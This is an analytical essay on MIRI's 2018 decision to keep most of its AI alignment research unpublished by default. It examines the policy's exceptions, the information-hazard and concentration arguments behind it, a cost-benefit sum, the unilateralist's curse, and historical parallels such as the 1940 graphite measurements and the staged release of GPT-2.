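# Judging progress in unpublished AI alignment research: MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy

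## MIRI and its 2018 decision to keep most research internal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Its leaders think AI that surpasses human abilities is likely to cause human extinction if nobody solves that problem in time. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research results internal unless it decided to release them. The announcement raised the question of how the donors who fund MIRI, other researchers and possible recruits could tell whether its work was succeeding when they could not read the results.

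MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with the mission, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It began accepting donations in April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and best-known researcher, at first assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003, by MIRI's own account, the organisation turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. In 2013 it made mathematical research its focus. Nate Soares, who signed the 2018 announcement, was executive director from 2015 to 2023.

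MIRI is an American charity with 501(c)(3) status, funded by private gifts and foundation grants. Its income grew quickly in the years before the announcement. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that it raised $1.58 million in 2015 and $2.29 million in 2016. It then received large gifts of cryptocurrency near a market peak and, as MIRI (2017) told donors that December, the first $1.25 million of a three-year grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grantmaker. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported just over $5.1 million from 637 contributors. Nearly half came from two of them, Open Philanthropy ($1.4 million) and an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum ($1.02 million).

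### What MIRI published before 2018

Until 2017, most of MIRI's visible output was in agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that reason and make decisions. MIRI published its first agenda for this work in 2014. The standard theory of decision-making treats an agent as if it were outside its environment and could model all of it. A real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. It would also have to reason about itself, and some of its parts might work against each other. MIRI's researchers wanted to know what good reasoning means for such an agent.

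By late 2017, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant had sorted the work into four problems: how an agent should weigh actions it will not take, how it can model a world that contains it, how it can avoid producing subsystems with goals of their own, and how it can safely hand a task to another agent or to a successor.

The best-known result is in the 2016 paper "Logical Induction", which describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and revising them as computation goes on. The paper proves that no betting strategy that a computer can run efficiently could win unlimited money against those probabilities while risking only a limited stake.

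In the announcement, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares (2018) gives a longer list of what he considers MIRI's contributions. It includes timeless decision theory and its successors, early work on corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down), and the argument that a well-aligned AI is at least possible in theory. Soares says the list is his own assessment, but a reader could look up most of the items and disagree with him.

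MIRI withheld some research even before its 2018 policy made nondisclosure the default. Its 2017 strategy post mentions earlier research it had kept from the public, and Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, recalls that the group tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it.

### Deconfusion

Soares writes that MIRI wants its research to produce "deconfusion", by which he means being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He writes that his thoughts then were confusion in various arrangements, and that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. At twenty he could think about infinity clearly because he had learned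 concepts that Georg Cantor, who founded the modern theory of infinite sets, and others had laboured to produce. What matters most to Soares about deconfusion is that once somebody has achieved it, other people can acquire it easily.

Getting to that stage can take a long time, which Soares illustrates with an example from physics. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena using an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday, invented a formal language for the subject and, in Soares's telling, reduced those pages to three lines, though textbooks now usually print four equations. Soares calls most of MIRI's 2018 research "a form of rambling", comparable at best to Faraday's journal, and expects it to become easy to share only after somebody has distilled it.

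Soares argues that researchers could arrive at very capable AI by trial and error, much as evolution arrived at human brains without any model of what it was doing. Evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced people who use birth control. He fears a similar mismatch between what developers train an AI system for and what the system ends up pursuing, and he doubts that present concepts of "optimization" or of "aiming" a system are precise enough to prevent it. He admits that he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense himself if pressed to define those words.

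Deconfusion is hard to demonstrate to others. Soares says the theorems about logical induction excited him less than the fact that someone could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. Machine-learning researchers do not use the method, and he never expected them to. He concedes that the evidence of progress in the newer research consisted mainly of abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

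### The research directions that MIRI began in 2017

The unpublished programme at the centre of the 2018 policy had started a year and a half earlier. On April 30, 2017, MIRI wrote that it would spend the year on new research directions that were "very preliminary and exploratory". It was unsure how much they might also help research on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do rather than whether they do what their makers intend. It therefore planned to keep the work private at least through late 2017 and to reassess in the autumn how much effort the work deserved. Staff had also come to think it somewhat more likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, would arrive before 2035.

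By December of that year MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. Soares explains that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new research. The new work grew out of ideas that he, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein had developed, and Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of it around 2015.

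Soares disclosed three research themes in 2018. The most ambitious was a search for new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent, the method behind today's neural networks, adjusts a network's many numerical settings a little at a time in the direction that reduces its errors. The resulting network often works well, but nobody designed its inner workings, and they are hard to understand. MIRI hoped to find a method with similarly broad uses that would produce systems people could understand and align from the start. It did not aim to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency, and Soares said the new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures anytime soon.

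A related theme was working out parts of cognition that can be "very transparent as cognition", without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. MIRI also ran experiments on alignment problems that Soares considered deeper than any that people had yet put into a computational environment, though he did not say which problems.

The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that checks whether a program's parts are consistent before running it, and they often thought about the code in terms of type theory, the branch of logic behind such checks. Soares presented this to engineers as one of the attractions of the job, because questions such as whether the code type-checks or whether there is a proof have clear answers. But a program or proof can pass these tests without bringing anyone closer to aligned AI.

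Soares described no algorithm and reported no experiment. The nearest thing to a result was his statement that, while working mainly on the new directions, he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, an online question session, Shlegeris could say only that his undisclosed work involved various kinds of mathematics and writing related code. Outsiders therefore knew that the programme sought to replace neural-network training, while much other alignment work tried to make it safer, but they had nothing to test.

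### The rule and its exceptions

Soares writes that from then on, "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless MIRI makes "an explicit decision to release those results", based "usually on a specific anticipated safety upside". MIRI calls research under this policy "nondisclosed-by-default".

The rule applied to "most" research, so it was never a commitment to complete silence. The word "upside" means that a researcher's belief that a result is harmless is not enough to justify publishing it, because someone must also expect publication to do some good. Soares argued that insights into alignment might also speed up AI capabilities, and that researchers think more freely when they do not expect to share their thoughts.

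The policy broke with computer scientists' custom of posting their papers in open repositories. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), published six days after the announcement, presented the move as the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous AI research. Its opening sentence described MIRI as the first to "stop openly publishing all of its findings", which a hurried reader could take to mean that MIRI would publish nothing.

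MIRI continued to publish some research after the announcement. Four days later, its newsletter (MIRI, 2018) listed several new public posts on decision theory and the complete text of *Embedded Agency*, a long introduction to agent foundations by Garrabrant and Abram Demski. MIRI also kept hiring for agent foundations, though more slowly than for engineering, and recruited largely from people its researchers had met through public discussion of the subject.

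MIRI described the policy as applying to its research overall, so it covered agent foundations as well as the engineering work. A larger share of MIRI's 2018 research went unpublished than Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, had expected when he made his forecasts for that year. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) confirmed that the bulk of MIRI's other programmes was also nondisclosed by default. So some agent foundations research was published and some was not, and outsiders could not tell in what proportion.

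Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the influential 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, joined MIRI's staff that year and was the clearest exception to the policy. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019), he wrote that his research would "remain public by default" and that MIRI had agreed that his agenda was a reasonable exception. He said he would still review possible harms before publishing, but would try to release anything he did not think posed a meaningful risk.

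A commenter on Hubinger's post reads the policy more loosely, writing that a research programme should be made public without much bureaucracy if everyone working on it thinks it obviously should be. The commenter reasons that the policy exists to spare researchers premature decisions about publication, not to overrule their considered ones. MIRI (2019) noted in that year's fundraising post that Soares had recently expressed similar thoughts. This reading is more relaxed than the 2018 wording, under which harmlessness alone was not enough reason to publish. It is hard to tell from outside which of the two better described daily practice.

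### How the rule differs from other kinds of secrecy

State classification is based on law. Officials mark documents at fixed levels, readers need a clearance, and disclosure can be a crime. An American official who classifies a document must normally be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. MIRI, a private charity, chose its own rule and could drop it at any time. The rule applied to results before anyone had identified a danger in them.

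Soares compares MIRI to startups in stealth mode, because many founders had found that secrecy helped them focus. But a startup usually hides its product only until launch, after which customers judge it. MIRI had no launch planned, and it described its early insights as having little practical use to anyone yet.

MIRI's policy was closer to delayed publication. Soares accepted that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach AI developers to be useful, and he wrote of "potentially very long delays". But an embargo ends on a set date or at an event such as the filing of a patent, while MIRI's results stayed unpublished until somebody decided to release them.

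The policy left open the possibility of sharing research with a limited group. Soares mentioned other closed safety groups, and groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good, as possible recipients of particular findings. However, he did not name a standing group of recipients, and no outside body gained a right to see the work.

### The costs that MIRI conceded

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

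- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- It would lose some of the benefit of speeding up other people's research by sharing insights as they arose.
- It would receive fewer useful ideas and less scientific feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere.
- It would find it harder to raise money, since prospective donors would have less evidence on whether the work was worth supporting.
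- It would bear the social and logistical costs of keeping research private.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work hard to offset the first through workshops and recruiting. The second did not worry him much, since he doubted that outsiders were gaining a lot from MIRI's half-formed ideas. MIRI would probably bear the other three in full, including the one about donors. Elsewhere in the post he adds that releasing a finding late gives others less time to build on it, and that outsiders might waste effort rediscovering it.

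MIRI did not adopt such a policy years earlier because the drawbacks would have been harder to bear. By 2018 it saw outreach as less of a special strength, and money was still a constraint but a smaller one, partly because of the cryptocurrency gifts and the Open Philanthropy grant.

Under the fourth cost, Soares counts the donors' difficulty as a loss to MIRI, which might raise less money. His list omits the loss to the donors, which is at least as great, since they could keep funding a stalled programme and have no independent way of finding out.

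MIRI began new research directions in early 2017 and kept them out of public view from the start. In November 2018 it made nondisclosure the default for most of its research. In December 2020 MIRI announced that it was shifting its main efforts away from the 2017 directions, which Soares said had "largely failed".

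## The argument that publication could be dangerous

One of MIRI's reasons for withholding research was that a true finding can do harm once others have it. MIRI and others call such risks information hazards, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

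Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, because a capable reader can work out the rest. Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which someone draws attention to an idea that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has many methods to consider, and a warning about the most dangerous one shortens the search.

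Bostrom also sorted information hazards by the kind of harm. In an enemy hazard the information strengthens an opponent, while in a development hazard progress in some field gives people new abilities that turn out badly, even without an enemy. MIRI worried about an idea hazard of the developmental kind, in which ordinary AI developers would use its insights to build more powerful systems before anyone knew how to align them. Keeping its results from a few malicious people would not remove the danger, because the developers who might misapply the insights were the same people who would eventually need them.

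### The argument and its two analogies

Soares does not lay out the argument formally, but it has four premises:

1. An insight into how to align AI may also help people build more capable AI.
2. It is very hard to tell in advance which insights will do so.
3. MIRI can publish a withheld result later, but it cannot take back a published one.
4. MIRI will know more later about where an insight leads, and so will make a better decision.

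He concludes that MIRI should be conservative about releasing information and accept delays. He never states the premise about taking results back, but relies on it when he writes that the policy preserves MIRI's options. He also says that he is describing how he thinks about the decision, and doesn't expect this to lead every rational person to the same policy.

Two pieces of mathematics illustrate how alignment research might or might not help capabilities. The harmless one is interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers only approximately, and rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If one number lies between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 5, their sum lies between 4 and 7. The method takes careful thought to develop, and it guarantees that the error is no larger than the user assumed, but it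 does not speed up calculations such as the matrix multiplications in neural networks. Soares writes that if MIRI's insights are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as it can so that AI developers adopt them.

Probability theory is the worrying example. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms. Yet probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats from other pictures by itself, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. Soares finds it quite plausible that the concepts needed for alignment would be like probability theory in this respect, since deep scientific insights have often had practical uses that nobody expected.

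The probability example supports secrecy less than it first appears to. Mathematicians began to develop probability theory in the seventeenth century, more than three hundred years before neural networks could classify images well. If an insight takes a long time to help capabilities, alignment researchers have a long time to use it first. They would also have needed probability theory themselves, since logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities.

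### Why the date of advanced AI matters

Soares concedes that the worry matters less if existing deep learning methods are already close to producing AGI, because new theory from MIRI would have little time to influence capabilities research. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

A related disagreement is about how people will build AGI. In the comments on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that linked to the announcement, a user called rk contrasted MIRI's view with that of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. As rk described it, MIRI's view is that intelligence may require many fundamental insights, and making it safe does too, so researchers should share such insights cautiously. Christiano's view is that developers may reach AGI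 without fundamental insights, by extending existing methods. Somebody who holds Christiano's view has much less reason to fear a theoretical paper. The most capable AI systems built since 2018 have been neural networks trained by gradient descent, which fits his view better than MIRI's.

The harm from withholding research also depends on timing. It is greater if AGI is near, because other researchers then have only a few years to build on an insight, and each year of delay uses up a large part of them. Soares concedes that withholding research does some harm but does not connect this to his remarks on timelines. He could reply that little would be lost if AGI is near, because alignment work would then have to apply directly to deep learning, and MIRI was not concentrating on that.

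### Whether research can be both useless and hazardous

Soares claims that MIRI's early research is of little use to practitioners, and also that it might be dangerous to share. Both claims can be true if they refer to different times. He thinks it is hard to know what ideas an insight may lead to five or ten years later, so a theory that no engineer wants in 2018 could still matter in 2028.

However, the obscurity of the work makes it less hazardous as well as less useful. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyzes when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would protect against misuse. A published result helps someone do harm only if they come across it, understand it, and have the money and additional knowledge to apply it. The people who gain most can use the result but could not have discovered it themselves.

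These conditions were hard to meet for MIRI's work in 2018. Soares reports that he repeatedly found deep misunderstandings among people who had read some of MIRI's papers and tried to work out why it did the research. He infers from this that they were not getting much out of his ideas. It also makes it unlikely that many AI developers would have used those ideas to build better products.

Publication would be more dangerous once MIRI had explained its ideas clearly, as Maxwell did for Faraday's, but it would also be more useful. Deciding whether to publish a finished theory would therefore be harder than deciding about the early notes. The main reason to withhold the notes is that few people would gain from them, and the danger is a supporting reason.

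### Prediction and delay

MIRI's premise that it is very hard to tell which insights will help capabilities applies to the research it withheld and also to the agent foundations work it went on publishing in the same month. Checking the safety of logical induction before releasing it makes sense only if MIRI could learn something about the risk by checking. Soares's claim that prediction is very difficult is compatible with some results being much safer than others.

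To decide better later, MIRI would need to learn more about where its insights lead. It could develop an insight towards capabilities itself, but that would take its small staff away from alignment. Or it could wait to see what outsiders did with similar ideas, but by then its own secrecy would have achieved little. If the dangerous consequences of an insight take five or ten years to appear, a delay of one or two years might teach MIRI almost nothing.

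Withholding a result, like publishing one, has effects that MIRI cannot undo. Other researchers do not get back the years they worked without it. Secrecy can also attract the interest it is supposed to prevent. Bostrom writes that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into finding it. MIRI's announcement, which named its research themes but withheld the details, is the kind of hint Bostrom has in mind, though such broad themes would not help a competitor much.

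Bostrom himself writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of information are so large. He also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings need protection from scrutiny. He considers giving outsiders a part in deciding which areas of knowledge to promote, because scholars tend to favour their own field, whereas MIRI's policy left these decisions to MIRI.

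### A sum for deciding whether to publish

Some simple arithmetic helps to show what the disagreement is about. Suppose that sharing a result would speed up alignment research by b months. Suppose also that there is a chance p that sharing it would bring dangerous AI forward, which would cost alignment researchers H months. On average, publishing helps only if b is greater than p × H, so MIRI should publish only when p is below b/H. With b at half a month and H at six months, the threshold is 0.5/6, or about 8%. Nobody has measured either quantity, and the threshold changes a great deal with them:

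| Gain to alignment (b) | Threshold for p if H is 6 months | Threshold for p if H is 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 months | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 2 months | 33% | 8.3% |

Soares thinks outsiders would gain little from publication, which puts him near the top of the table, where even a small risk is enough reason to withhold. Someone who thinks other researchers could build on MIRI's work would be near the bottom. They could disagree about publishing even if they agreed about the danger.

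The argument also requires a value for p, which MIRI says is very hard to estimate, and that difficulty does not show that p is large. By 2018 MIRI had been publishing mathematical research for years, and machine-learning researchers had not taken up its best-known result. This suggests that p was low for research of that kind, although a few years is a short time to judge by. It may have been higher for the new directions, because a replacement for gradient descent with equally broad uses would interest every AI developer.

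The calculation so far compares publishing now with never publishing, but MIRI's policy was to wait and decide later. Suppose that waiting would show for certain whether a result was harmful, and that a fraction d of the benefit would survive the delay. MIRI would then publish only if the result proved safe, so the expected gain from waiting would be (1 − p) × d × b, compared with b − p × H for publishing at once. With b = 0.5 and H = 6 as before, waiting is better when p exceeds about 4% if half of the benefit survives, or about 1% if nine-tenths survives.

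So a small worry can justify a delay if waiting does little harm and MIRI learns from it. If MIRI learns nothing by waiting, delay only reduces the benefit of publishing, and MIRI should publish at once or not at all. The most important of the four premises is therefore that MIRI will be better informed if it decides later. Soares offers little support for this beyond saying that future versions of MIRI will obviously be better placed to judge.

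### If other people find the result anyway

Soares counts rediscovery by outsiders as wasted effort, but it also makes secrecy less effective. Shevlane and Dafoe list independent discovery as one factor that reduces the harm from publishing, since people who would have found something out anyway gain little from reading about it.

How this affects the calculation depends on whether the other discoverer would publish. Suppose there is an even chance that AI developers would find a result and use it without publishing. Half of the expected harm from publication would then happen regardless, so the threshold for p doubles, from about 8% to about 17%. But if the other discoverer would publish, alignment researchers would also get the result without MIRI. The benefit and harm of publishing then shrink by the same proportion, and the threshold stays at about 8%.

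Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not justify publishing something by saying that another group soon will. They want each researcher to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Otherwise, every group could publish something dangerous and use the others as its excuse. We can apply the same test to MIRI's policy. If every alignment group withheld its results by default, no group could build on another's work. Soares would probably answer that the policy was meant for MIRI alone. He thought that most people motivated by AI safety were already doing outreach, and that MIRI was better suited to working directly on the problem.

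### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when several people hold the same dangerous information and any one of them can release it, release happens too often, even if they all care only about the common good.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" models N people who each estimate the value of an action, such as publishing a paper, with an independent random error. Each person acts if their own estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides whether the paper is published. Suppose the true value of publishing is negative, and each person has a chance m of mistakenly publishing. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − m)<sup>N</sup>. If the errors are normally distributed and the true value is one standard deviation below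 zero, m is about 16%. The chance of a mistaken release is then about 50% with four people and over 80% with ten.

They propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing their evidence, holding a vote, imagining how a vote would go, or demanding stronger evidence before acting. In a version of the model where the action's value is as uncertain as each person's estimate of it, each of four people should hold back unless their own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

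MIRI's policy resembles this advice, since the organisation decided about release rather than the individual researcher. But the curse arises only when several people can release the same information. If only MIRI had a particular insight, no outsider could release it too early, and MIRI would have no extra reason under this model to withhold it.

The model can also count against secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same bias appears in the opposite direction when any one person can block something that needs everyone's agreement, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Soares describes closed research retreats at MIRI where participants understood that nobody would share the ideas, except perhaps after a long bureaucratic process and "with everyone's active support". If five people must all agree to release a result, and releasing it would actually be good by one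 standard deviation, there is about a 58% chance that at least one objects. Soares describes this rule only for retreats and closed rooms, so it may not have applied to MIRI's other decisions.

A secretive group also has difficulty consulting other people, which is the most obvious remedy. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that sharing the evidence may be the act in dispute. MIRI could have imagined how other alignment researchers would vote, but people tend to imagine that others agree with them.

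People disagree about whether to suppress unilateral impulses at all. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on an admission in the paper it responds to, that the paper's principle might not have done well if people had always followed it. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, probably against the wishes of most colleagues who had access to them. The original paper replies that successful dissent may simply be easier to remember than harmful dissent, and that scholars in earlier times may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was good for them.

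### What other alignment researchers lose

The b in the sum stands for what other people could do with MIRI's results, and some of those people described what they would lose in the comments on Bensinger's post. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make breakthroughs in AI alignment were not yet researchers. A talented student who hoped to join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its work and arrive having already thought along the right lines. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it understood a topic well enough to be confident the notes were safe.

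The commenter TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited agency, including systems designed to have little impact on the world. He worried that he would spend his time duplicating insights MIRI already had about some new kind of optimization, but he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial.

Other comments were examples of the feedback that MIRI was giving up. John Maxwell argued that MIRI used the word "optimization" for two things that had little in common: finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, and an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Charlie Steiner doubted that any alternative to neural networks could recognise cats without being complicated. Both were responding to a few sentences in a public announcement, so they could not know whether MIRI's researchers had already dealt with these points, or comment on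 the algorithms themselves.

Maxwell also saw a possible advantage in teams working separately. NASA has had three teams write the same software independently, because all three are unlikely to make the same mistake. Groups that do not read each other's research might likewise avoid sharing blind spots. But NASA compares the three programs in the end, and alignment researchers could compare their work with MIRI's only after MIRI published it.

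### The graphite measurements of 1940

The strongest historical example for MIRI's side comes from nuclear physics. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite and heavy water can both serve as moderators, but heavy water was very scarce. In 1940 American physicists found that graphite would work and kept the finding secret. German physicists rejected graphite in favor of heavy water, and they never built a working reactor during the war.

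The physicists had failed to keep an earlier discovery secret. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried in early 1939 to stop colleagues from publishing evidence that splitting uranium atoms releases neutrons. This evidence meant that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists still submit their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

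Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published its first results and declined to join the agreement. Joliot disliked secrecy in science on principle. His group also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared losing credit and funding to competitors who published. Like Enrico Fermi in New York, they thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all. When Fermi heard that the French had published, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released each time an atom split, which determined whether a chain reaction was possible. Joliot's decision illustrates the unilateralist's curse, since he was neither careless nor hostile, and his choice was enough to defeat the others' plan.

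A year later, physicists succeeded in keeping their findings about graphite secret. According to the official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson improved the measurements of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons in work done in the spring of 1940. By June the Columbia University group had concluded that a mixture of graphite and uranium was probably the easiest way to produce a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, decided against publishing the value for carbon. Weart lists the suitability of carbon among the unpublished discoveries of that spring.

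In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured the neutron absorption of German graphite. Absorption is measured in millibarns, and a good moderator has a low value. Bothe obtained 9.2 for the graphite and subtracted 1.7 for the impurities he could find, which left 7.5 for carbon itself. Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3. Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable. In the usual version of the story this was a mistake, and publishing the American figure would have exposed it.

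Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They found that both sides had used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made all their absorption figures about 20% too high. More importantly, German graphite really was too impure. It contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, in amounts equivalent to 6.6 parts per million. The figure for the best American graphite, measured the same way and corrected for the wartime error, was 1.4. American manufacturers had unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, whereas Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940.

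On this account, publishing the American measurement would have helped Germany less than the usual story implies, because the Germans would still have needed purer graphite. Bothe might have learned from it that impurities were the problem. But Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, found the boron only months after Bothe's experiment, though Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly. There is a little evidence on the other side, since a manager at Siemens, which made the graphite, told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer material in 1940. We can't be certain what the Germans would have done with the American measurement.

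The physicists at Columbia could not have known about German coke supplies, and their decision was reasonable given what they knew. The war had begun, they had a specific enemy in mind, and the finding was clearly useful for building a reactor. In the sum, H was enormous and p was far from negligible. MIRI could not point to any such specific danger. It withheld findings because it did not know what they might lead to, and it applied the rule to most of its results, whereas Pegram withheld one number.

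### The debate over GPT-2

The same question came up in mainstream AI research in February 2019, three months after MIRI's announcement, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text. OpenAI held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. OpenAI released the model in stages and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

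Shevlane and Dafoe describe several other researchers who disagreed with OpenAI's decision. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat and defend against it. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced and published a version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first said that such models were not dangerous. He later said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason to publish them.

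Shevlane and Dafoe think these critics borrowed too much from computer security. A software maker can often fix a disclosed flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet, but many other dangers have no such fix. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and building owners who learned in 2003 that a single ordinary key could reveal the master key had no cheap way to fix their locks. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably improves security less in AI than in software.

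That conclusion gives MIRI some support, though Shevlane and Dafoe were writing mainly about deliberate misuse, and MIRI feared that well-meaning developers would lose control of their systems. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as letting people monitor how scientists spend their money. They recommend comparing a range of options, such as publishing an insight without the code or sharing it only with other scientists. Soares left open the option of sharing with selected groups but did not compare it with keeping everything internal.

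## The argument that secrecy helps researchers concentrate

MIRI also expected secrecy to make its own researchers more productive, whatever outsiders might do with the results. Soares makes three claims about this in the announcement, often without separating them. He argues that researchers censor their own thoughts if they might have to share any idea they have, that thinking about how work will look to an audience takes up attention, and that half-formed results take a long time to write up but are of little use to other people. He expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably, even after accounting for its drawbacks.

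### Self-censorship

Many researchers at MIRI knew that an alignment idea might one day lead to more capable AI, and they could not tell whether a new idea would do so without effort. Soares says this made many researchers flinch away from having such insights at all, and that he was among those who reported it. Almost any idea close to alignment could look dangerous until someone showed that it was harmless, so he thinks the area they avoided may have contained most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

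Secrecy let MIRI postpone the safety check. Researchers had previously worried that an idea might be dangerous before mentioning it even to colleagues. Under the new policy they could discuss it freely, and someone would assess the danger only if MIRI considered releasing it. Suppose a group has a hundred ideas in a year and ten turn out to be worth developing. If the group checks ideas only before release, it makes at most ten assessments, all of ideas it knows well, instead of a hundred assessments of ideas nobody understands yet. Soares adds that the change helped even when the fear later looked silly.

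His evidence is that researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely after MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats. He does not report how many people took part, what they produced in an ordinary week, or whether the additional ideas were any good. A retreat also takes people away from their email and puts them in a room with colleagues, which may help whether or not the discussion is secret. Still, the researchers are the best witnesses to whether they were holding back, which would be hard to observe in any other way. MIRI could have learned more by holding some retreats with the secrecy rule and some without it, and asking a colleague who did not know which was which to judge the ideas.

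This argument surprised Ben Pace, a commenter on Bensinger's post, more than the other arguments did, and he asked whether it matched other people's experience. Davidmanheim replied that it did. People who work on biosecurity avoid talking publicly about how to prevent the attacks they worry about, in case they give someone the idea, and he thought that keeping thought and discussion apart had a real downside. But the barrier he describes is between what people think and what they tell the public. MIRI's policy imposes that same barrier, with the aim of removing one within researchers' own thinking. His comment supports Soares's view that caution is a burden, but it does not show that secrecy reduces that burden.

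It is also unclear how much secrecy the argument requires. Researchers normally talk privately before they publish, and nobody was asking MIRI to publish its conversations. If self-censorship was the problem, MIRI could have promised its staff that nothing would be released until they had assessed it, and then published whatever passed. The 2018 rule went further, because MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares could answer that researchers who know a decision about publication is coming will start to anticipate it while still thinking, and that only a long period of expected privacy prevents this. That is plausible, but the reports from closed rooms do not settle it, since those rooms had the strictest rule and Soares does not describe a milder one.

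### Attention

Soares writes that people have to spend a long time in a closed room before they realise how much mental effort goes into imagining how their research will look to others. He adds that people in the early stages of a science have often worked alone or in remote places, and suggests that this made it easier to slowly develop a new way of dividing up a problem without repeatedly translating it into everyone else's language. But he doesn't consider the effect on attention "a major consideration on its own".

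Pace was more enthusiastic and called this part of the announcement trivially correct. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked in isolation from 1945 to 1948 and believed those years taught him to rely on his own judgement. Grothendieck later met many mathematicians who were quicker than he was, but he thought most of them had left little mark on the subject because they stayed within a framework that others had set out.

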